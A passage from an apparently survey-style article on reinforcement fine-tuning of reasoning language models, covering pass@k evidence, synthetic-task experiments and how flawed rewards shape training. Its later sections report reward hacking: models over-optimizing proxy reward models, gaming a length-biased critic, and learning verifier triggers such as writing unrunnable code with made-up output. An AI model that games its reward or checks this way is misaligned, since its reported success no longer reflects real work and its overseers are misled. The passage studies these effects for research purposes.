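The weighted method kept most of the gain in pass@1. On three of the four benchmarks, it prevented losses but did not expand the set of problems the model could solve. The 10-point rise on AIME 2025 represents three more problems solved in one training run.

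### Training runs that raised pass@256

Other researchers blame the short duration and narrow data of most training runs. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They also periodically reset the reference model, which loosens the limit set by the KL penalty. They reported that the trained model beat its starting model over a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the starting model failed in every attempt. Training length alone is unlikely to explain these gains, because pass@256 fell steadily in the 450-update run on 2,000 olympiad problems.

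Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems slightly too hard for a model to solve. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to sort the problems by difficulty, then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what it could solve. They then ran GRPO on problems across a range of difficulties, including both unsolved and solvable ones. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models.

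Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, the curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting versions had not solved, but failed on about 38 that the starting versions had solved.

This improvement is hard to credit to reinforcement fine-tuning because the model also received a teacher's solutions. These were few, but they showed the model how to solve problems at the limit of its ability, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model given them without the GRPO stage. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256, although DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scores almost 29% in a single attempt. Perhaps a tight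 token budget cut off the larger model's answers, in which case some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the budget.

The largest gap between trained and starting models at high k comes from a task that is uncommon in pretraining data. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct without stating how to compute them. They first trained their 27-billion-parameter model on about 19,500 examples, then applied reinforcement fine-tuning on other problems.

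The starting model, in this case one already fine-tuned on examples, solved 85.7% of 300 test problems at k = 256. The trained model solved 96.3% at the same k. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. At k = 8, the trained model had already reached 88.2%, which is higher than the starting model's score at k = 256.

The reward probably helped because it gave partial credit in six stages, for instance when a specification compiled but failed its tests. For this model, 37% of specification groups contained no fully successful rollout. A pass-or-fail reward would have given those groups no signal. With partial credit, rewards differed within 88% of them, so the model could improve on problems it had not yet solved.

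This is good evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning can widen the range of problems a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. The supervised stage had damaged the model's general abilities, lowering its AIME 2025 score from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement fine-tuning brought it back to 69.3%. Some of the gain on specifications may also be recovered ability rather than new ability. Success also depended partly on language models' judgments, in both training and testing, although experts confirmed 90 of the 100 accepted specifications they reviewed.

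### Finishing, reliability and reach

A cut-off answer counts as a failure, however good its reasoning. Chen and colleagues stopped answers at 4,096 tokens, so a trained model could solve more problems within the limit just by writing shorter answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from better reasoning in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length.

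The method rests on the fact that pass@1 equals the share of answers that finish within the token budget times the accuracy of those finished answers. A change in pass@1 then splits into

finishing = change in the finishing rate × trained model's accuracy on finished answers,

reliability = starting model's finishing rate × change in accuracy on finished answers.

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 points come from finishing more answers and 0.60 × 0.10 = 6 from getting more of the finished answers right. The split depends somewhat on convention, and would be 15 and 9 if the change in finishing were weighted by the starting model's accuracy and the change in accuracy by the trained model's finishing rate.

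Reach covers the problems that Yang treats as possible new knowledge. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. Reach is the sum of the trained model's pass@1 on problems the starting model left unsolved, minus the sum of the starting model's pass@1 on problems the trained model left unsolved, all divided by the total number of problems. A model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves, but this should affect both models about equally, so the subtraction is meant to cancel the effect. The finishing and reliability terms exclude what reach counts, so the three terms add up to the whole change.

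Yang tested the models on mathematics, which all of them had trained on, and on physics, which few had. With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the changes in score. The next table uses the budget each model trained under and gives average changes on 300 physics problems, in percentage points:

| Group of models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
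| 16 whose starting models nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets, two in physics and two in mathematics.

A small net figure could hide large gains offset by large losses, so Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Five of these held up under further checks. Of the 121 cases that got the fullest check, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models answered again, and in nine it was due to the form of the answer. A separate comparison covered problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts. A language model identified 26 decisive steps in the trained models' solutions. All 26 also appeared in the starting models'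 attempts, but the trained models carried them through more reliably.

A problem counts toward reach only if the starting model finished every attempt at it and never solved it. This rule matters most for a later version of ProRL, trained for 3,000 updates with a budget of 8,000 tokens. By Yang's main measure, its whole gain in physics came from finishing. Its reach would be 6.7 points if the measure also counted problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. Giving the starting models more tokens does not fully settle whether such problems should count. With a budget of 64,000, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems of this kind that the trained models had got right.

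Yang counts these as changes in behavior, partly because the deciding step appeared in the starting models' attempts on 56 of the 57 such problems checked. That is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what counts as new, since a model that has every step available but never combines them within 64,000 tokens still cannot solve the problem in practice.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

If training mainly makes a model favor answers to which it already gives high probability, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using power sampling, which draws answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. With a power of 4, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would have probabilities of 87%, 11% and 2%. The power applies to the probability of a whole answer, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites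 part of an answer and accepts or rejects the new version.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with reinforcement fine-tuning under the same limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the training gain for three pairs of models. On AIME, it recovered none of the gain beyond what the starting model achieved by always choosing the most probable token. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025 with power sampling, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% when always choosing the most probable token. Power sampling worked poorly on long answers, and the share without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so a longer limit or more rewriting might help.

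Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with a mixture of the two models. At each position, they compared the models' most probable next tokens. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the starting model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the starting model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. The mixture took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

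Four percent of an average answer is still about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the starting model writes afterward. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the starting model's own.

The trained model usually begins with "Alright". Forcing the starting model to begin with the same word raised its score to 13.2%, and this change alone accounted for 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, mostly because of the particular tokens the trained model chose. When the starting model's own most probable token was used in the same positions, the score was only 14.7%.

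Imitating the visible signs of careful reasoning did not work. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut the score to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word about six times per answer. In successful mixed answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes. The trained model's contribution seems to depend on context, which is why a fixed rule or general sharpening cannot reproduce it.

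Zhang and colleagues also ran the mixture through the repeated-sampling test:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The starting and trained models score about the same at 256 attempts, as in many of the earlier comparisons, but the mixture scores 6 points higher than both. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the starting model falls just short of significance. Drawing each whole answer at random from one model or the other, in proportions that matched the mixture's pass@1, gave only 61.5%.

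The trained model's token choices therefore help on more problems than its own pass@256 indicates, and most of this benefit does not depend on the model's loss of variety. It is still unclear whether these choices allow solutions to problems that the starting model could never solve, because the starting model's score rose by 9 points between 128 and 256 attempts and showed no sign of leveling off.

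## Experiments with known pretraining data

When a model solves a problem after reinforcement fine-tuning that it failed in 256 attempts before, the fine-tuning may have produced a new solution or made a rare one more likely. If the model was pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text, nobody can check whether a similar solution was in the data. Some researchers therefore use small synthetic tasks with invented rules, so that they control what the model learns before reinforcement fine-tuning begins.

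### A grammar of rewriting rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built such a world from rules that replace one letter with several. For example, the rules a → qs, q → nd and s → iq can expand a into qs, then nds, then ndiq. Contraction runs the rules backward, as in ndiq → qiq → qs → a. The grammar has 20 letters with one to three rules each. No two rules have the same right-hand side, so a program can check every step.

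They pretrained a small language model from scratch on random chains of such steps, each applying a single rule. Then they gave the model a long word and had it write out the contractions back to the letter the word came from. GRPO rewarded an answer with 1 if it ended at the right letter and each line began with the word the previous line had reached, and with 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar.

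The crucial restriction was a limit of 256 tokens per answer. At difficulty 1, a solution that uses one rule at a time fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at difficulty 3 two steps too long, and so on, so the model needs shortcuts. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test added difficulties 4 and 5. The table shows how many of 16 test problems at each difficulty the pretrained model solved at least once:

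| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The pretrained model had failed 16,384 times in a row at each of these difficulties, so its average success rate was below 0.02%, at 95% confidence. Since training included no problems this hard, the model must have learned its shortcuts on easier ones, where it did produce correct answers, and then applied them to harder ones.

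The trained model learned more than brevity, since it wrote kinds of steps that its pretraining data never contained. However, the token limit makes these problems hard, and with more room the pretrained model might have solved some of them one rule at a time.

### How the shortcuts develop

One such shortcut is bae → a. If the grammar has rules contracting ae to c and bc to a, the ordinary route is bae → bc → a, and the shortcut skips bc. Other shortcuts apply two unrelated rules at once. For example, dffae → bc replaces dff with b and ae with c.

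Early in training, successful answers mostly applied one rule per step. Shortcuts that skip a middle word became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Shortcuts that apply unrelated rules together came later. The model discovered skipping shortcuts fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, it had already used most of the skipping shortcuts it wrote at earlier checkpoints.

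Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers in the same way but trains the model only to imitate the correct ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many combined steps, but most broke the grammar. An answer with an invalid step can still end at the right letter, and the model is then trained to imitate the whole answer, including that step.

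GRPO also uses the wrong answers. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct, and a particular step appears in k₊ of the correct answers and k₋ of the wrong ones. The advantages of all the answers that contain the step add up to

√(n(G − n)) × ( k₊/n − k₋/(G − n) ).

This is positive only if the step is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, an invalid step that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones gets 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages it, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat it. The difference comes from small samples. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction.

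Whether shortcuts appeared depended on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining chains, GRPO never reliably led to shortcuts. Adding contractions without placing them one after another made little difference. The model apparently needed pretraining examples that shrink a word over several steps, but not examples that combine those steps.

### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

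A shortcut in the grammar is a fixed string of letters, which the model might memorize. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, on simplifying Boolean circuits (chains of logic gates). They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens.

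The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but rarely solved circuits with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly hard groups of 40, with 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used shortcuts, and every step was valid.

The next table covers the test circuits on which each shortcut was possible. The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

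| Shortcut | Required during GRPO | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned an operation rather than a string. It also extended the idea of dropping a bracket with a constant value to a case that training never required, but it did not find a shortcut based on a different idea. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data must have included Boolean algebra, so this experiment does not control for prior knowledge as the grammar experiment does. However, the rule the model never applied is a textbook law, which suggests that it was not just recalling such laws.

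### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter, so func_15(func_16("aab")) is "«a»«b»".

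Yuan and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B work through examples with the function definitions in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on its correct answers without the definitions, so that it memorized the functions. Reinforcement fine-tuning used some of these functions and rewarded only correct outputs, and the test used the rest.

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on three or more nested functions stayed near zero. When the training problems included two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three and from 1% to 15% on four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems barely helped. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, Yue and colleagues had found that the lead shrank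 with more attempts.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. A model that had learned the string functions and two-number Countdown puzzles solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement fine-tuning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, without further Countdown training. The same fine-tuning did not help a model that had not learned the two-number puzzles.

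Llama has surely seen a lot of nested code, though, so nesting was hardly new to it. After the first stage, the most common error on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting altogether. Perhaps fine-tuning on single functions had taught the model to ignore it, and reinforcement fine-tuning partly reversed that. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a related objection, that with a large pretrained model it is hard to tell whether training teaches it to combine skills or amplifies patterns that pretraining already supports.

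### Which skills must come first

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, varied what a model knew beforehand. They invented biographies and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of the facts in training, while others appeared only in the prompt. Answering a combined question requires both kinds of fact. For example, the prompt names a magazine's new chief editor, and the model has to remember the job of that editor's business partner to answer the question.

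Supervised fine-tuning on questions that combined recalling facts with reading them from the prompt gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations, but 18% on chains with a relation that no training question had used. A model that had practiced the two skills only in separate exercises scored 35% and 24%. Reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled this model's scores. It did little for models that had learned only one of the two skills. Models that had started with some combined questions instead, and had similar scores before GRPO, also gained almost nothing.

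The model with both skills kept its lead over its starting model even at 512 attempts, whereas a model first fine-tuned on combined questions lost its lead by 32 attempts. Among the errors that the model with both skills kept making, 86% involved facts in the prompt before GRPO, while 70% involved facts it had to recall afterward. However, this model had already answered a quarter to a third of the combined questions correctly before GRPO, so training had plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

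Mastery of the separate skills is not enough when no correct answers appear. Qu taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit. All three did each operation almost perfectly but never solved a held-out problem that mixed them. The table gives pass@1 before and after GRPO, with and without 100 supervised examples of mixed problems:

| Model | Separate skills, before | Separate skills, after | With mixed examples, before | With mixed examples, after |
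|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma improved without mixed examples because it occasionally solved a training problem. Given 64 attempts at each of 2,000 such problems, it had solved 6 at least once. Qu also trained models on rotation alone and then on 300 mixed problems. These models still failed almost every test of addition by itself, yet GRPO raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. A model can therefore have a usable skill even if it fails when tested on that skill alone.

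This helps explain some results that seem to conflict. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but rarely solved problems that needed both, much like the model that Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement fine-tuning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if supervised training had included two-part chains. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples, perhaps because they began with two-function problems, which their model could often solve given many attempts.

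Reinforcement fine-tuning may not widen the range of problems a model can solve, even when the model can already reach some correct solutions. Ma and Anand gave Qwen3-8B 100 supervised examples of two-step programs in a language it could not use before, which brought its pass@64 on such programs to 20.4%. GRPO then added 2.1 points at 64 attempts but produced no detectable gain at 512, and PPO did not extend the range either. Giving partial credit or including written reasoning in the supervised examples did not change the outcome. Ma and Anand suggest that pretraining contributed to the gains in other studies but could not contribute here.

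### Longer problems and new shapes in Countdown

A model that solves longer problems may be repeating a familiar procedure more times or combining known steps in a new way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separated these two possibilities in Countdown. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68%, 68% and 75% of five-number puzzles, respectively, and 41%, 45% and 45% of six-number ones.

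To test for new combinations, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these forms. Before fine-tuning, it could already write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as fine-tuning used. Fine-tuning therefore taught it when to use forms it could already produce.

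Some forms stayed difficult, such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A/" before it has worked out the three-number expression that follows. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote four-number expressions that divide one number by an expression of three, 61% were correct, compared with 77% when the three-number part came first and 88% when there were two numbers on each side. The gap was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, at 80%, 83% and 91%. Average accuracy on puzzles of a given length would hide these differences.

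### How hard the training problems should be

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a test answer as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses could not raise pass@128.

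On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problem lengths the model trained on. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations improved both, raising pass@128 by up to 42 points. The pretrained model could solve problems of this length only occasionally. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not extend the model's range in the same way. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the opposing results, since standard mathematics and programming tests resemble material that pretraining already covers well.

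They also changed the setting of the problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, GRPO could not extend the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, with only two-operation problems, after GRPO the model solved problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. That 1% was still 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens.

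Another experiment split a fixed amount of compute between GRPO and mid-training, which is ordinary next-token training on problems like those used in GRPO. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat GRPO alone by 10.8%. Using 20% of the compute for GRPO gave the best pass@1 at 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% worked better on the hardest problems. A laboratory might therefore give GRPO less compute if it wants reliability on familiar tasks, and more if it wants its model to solve harder ones.

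### From toy tasks to large models

In all these experiments, the gains in range came when the model already had the necessary skills in some form and could sometimes reach a correct answer. This agrees with the coverage arguments about what sampling can discover. The finding is harder to apply to a large model because nobody has a complete list of the skills an olympiad problem requires, and most such problems have several solutions that divide into steps differently. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or fails to combine the skills it has.

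The numerical thresholds generalize even less well. A threshold of one percent in a small, uniform set of word problems is weak evidence of how much geometry or law a web-scale dataset needs. The pretraining data is fully known only for the grammar and the word problems of Zhang and colleagues, and both experiments used tiny models. They show that reinforcement fine-tuning can build procedures that were absent from pretraining, but not how much of the improvement in a model like R1 came from this.

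Effects that are large in toy tasks may also be modest in ordinary language. In Ma and Anand's program task, training on supervised examples that required two steps gave a pass@64 of about 18%, compared with 1% or less for examples that a one-step program could also solve. They tested the same distinction on HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from two passages. Training on questions that actually needed both passages raised the score for word overlap with the correct answer only from 75.2% to 79.1%.

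## How the gains depend on the reward

In the synthetic tasks, a program could always determine the right answer. Most other rewards contain mistakes, and reinforcement fine-tuning can teach a model to produce answers that score well only because of those mistakes. Several groups have measured this effect by training models on rewards with known flaws.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

In a classic OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judgment because having people grade every stage of every run would have cost too much. The gold model ranked 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked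 the score the gold model gave its answers.

They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for PPO,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, even though the proxy's own score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its start at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

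Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because the gold model is a neural network of the same type as the proxies, the experiment shows the shape of the decline but not how large it would be with human judges.

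This danger is the main reason DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining a reward model takes more compute and complicates the process.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

A newer experiment shows the same rise and fall in mathematics. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO and a verifier. This training also produced a critic that predicts how likely an answer is to be correct. They then froze the critic and continued training with its final prediction as the only reward.

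The critic was fairly good. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, it scored the right one higher about 84% of the time. But it also gave lower scores to longer answers, even when they were equally correct. Li and colleagues corrected for length to different degrees, and in other runs turned the corrected score into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold. All the runs below started from a model that scored 21.2% on AIME 2026:

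| Reward | Highest AIME 2026 score | Final score | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, no length correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Critic's score, weak correction | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Critic's score, medium correction | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Critic's score, full correction | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Pass or fail from the critic (mean of three runs) | 25.7% | 21.2% | Within 13% |
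| Verifier, ordinary PPO | 25.0% | 21.7% | About zero |

The peak of 29.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each test used eight answers to each of 30 problems, so the lead over ordinary PPO is ten answers out of 240. Each figure is also the best of some 25 to 30 noisy tests in a single run. The later fall is three times as large as that lead and came with an obvious shift to responses that the critic had never learned to judge. The model went from stating its answer about twice per response to 68 times, and nearly all its responses reached the token limit.

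The pass-or-fail version stayed stable because a score further above the threshold earned no extra reward. The share of answers it accepted still drifted slightly from the true success rate, exceeding it by at most 1 percentage point at the start and by about 5 points after 300 updates.

### Random and wrong rewards

The strangest results come from rewards that carry no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 updates, changing only what earned a reward:

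| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, rewarding answers at random and rewarding wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better. By contrast, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on random or wrong rewards.

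The MATH-500 gains are measured from a low baseline of 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found 64.3% for the same model, and from that baseline, random rewards add about 6 points and correct rewards about 14.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, and these were right far more often than the rest. Random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. Just making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacks the skill of solving problems this way.

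Random rewards can favor a habit even though the average advantage is zero whatever the model writes. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability was 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. Beyond that limit, rollouts with a positive advantage no longer push the probability up, while those with a negative advantage still push it down. A token whose probability was 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit never affects it. Random updates can therefore drift toward what the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady rise in accuracy and the use of code disappeared, although some runs still improved or declined by chance.

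Other papers propose different causes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that it switches the Qwen models to retrieving memorized answers. That would fit the evidence of leaked test problems, and Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave no reliable gain on fresh arithmetic problems. Performance on those problems collapsed rapidly when they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones.

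*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, based on OLMo-2. Two versions of that model changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also had very different effects depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a math problem. On this view, random rewards can make a behavior more usable only if the model can already produce it from the prompt. These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them implies that random rewards teach a model new mathematics.

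### How much random error training tolerates

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Suppose they occur at random, with rates f₊ and f₋. The average reward is then f₊ for a wrong answer and 1 − f₋ for a correct one, and the difference is

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋.

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves only this difference, J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) therefore predicts that training still works as long as J is above zero, but more slowly. It also predicts that the policy drifts when J is zero and learns to give wrong answers when J is below zero.

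Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard questions. Suppose a model solves a question 1% of the time, and the verifier's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 0.6 (J = 0.6). If all the verifier's errors are false negatives, every rewarded answer is correct, and in a large group a correct answer's advantage is on average 7.8 higher than a wrong one's, compared with 10.05 for a perfect verifier. If all its errors are false positives, only 2.5% of rewarded answers are correct, and the difference shrinks to 1.2.

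Experiments on code show an effect in the same direction. *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems, flipping the test results at chosen rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model solved 20.8% of validation problems with a perfect verifier. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

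Many runs have tolerated considerable noise in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Results stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that they did not establish a general threshold. In mathematics, the survey reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise.

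The same survey also reports worse results. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J is still 0.4 at that level. In another set of runs, with a KL penalty, a fixed budget and no clipping, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. In a further study, wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.

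### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random verifier errors are less harmful because a model can't make them more likely by changing how it writes an answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with errors that a model could learn to trigger. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the true reward was always known.

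With an accurate verifier, pass@1 reached 85.6%. It leveled off at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any response containing "python".

The words "Certainly" and "python" were equally easy to reward, but they came with different habits. A response that opens with "Certainly" can still get the arithmetic right, and learning stops once every response contains the word, because all rewards are then equal. Rewarding "python" strengthened the model's habit of writing code it could not run and making up the output, which made its answers wrong.

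The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that was rare at first could still cause total collapse. The damage tracked how often the starting model already wrote the trigger, multiplied by how far above average those rollouts scored. When a trigger earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

False negatives were much less harmful. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The model trained with it stopped using the mark and then caught up with the one trained with an accurate verifier. A verifier that rejected answers in English led models to answer in Chinese.

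Occasional access to an accurate verifier had limited benefit. When it was used for one update in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it for every second update, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

### Rule-based checkers, tests and model judges

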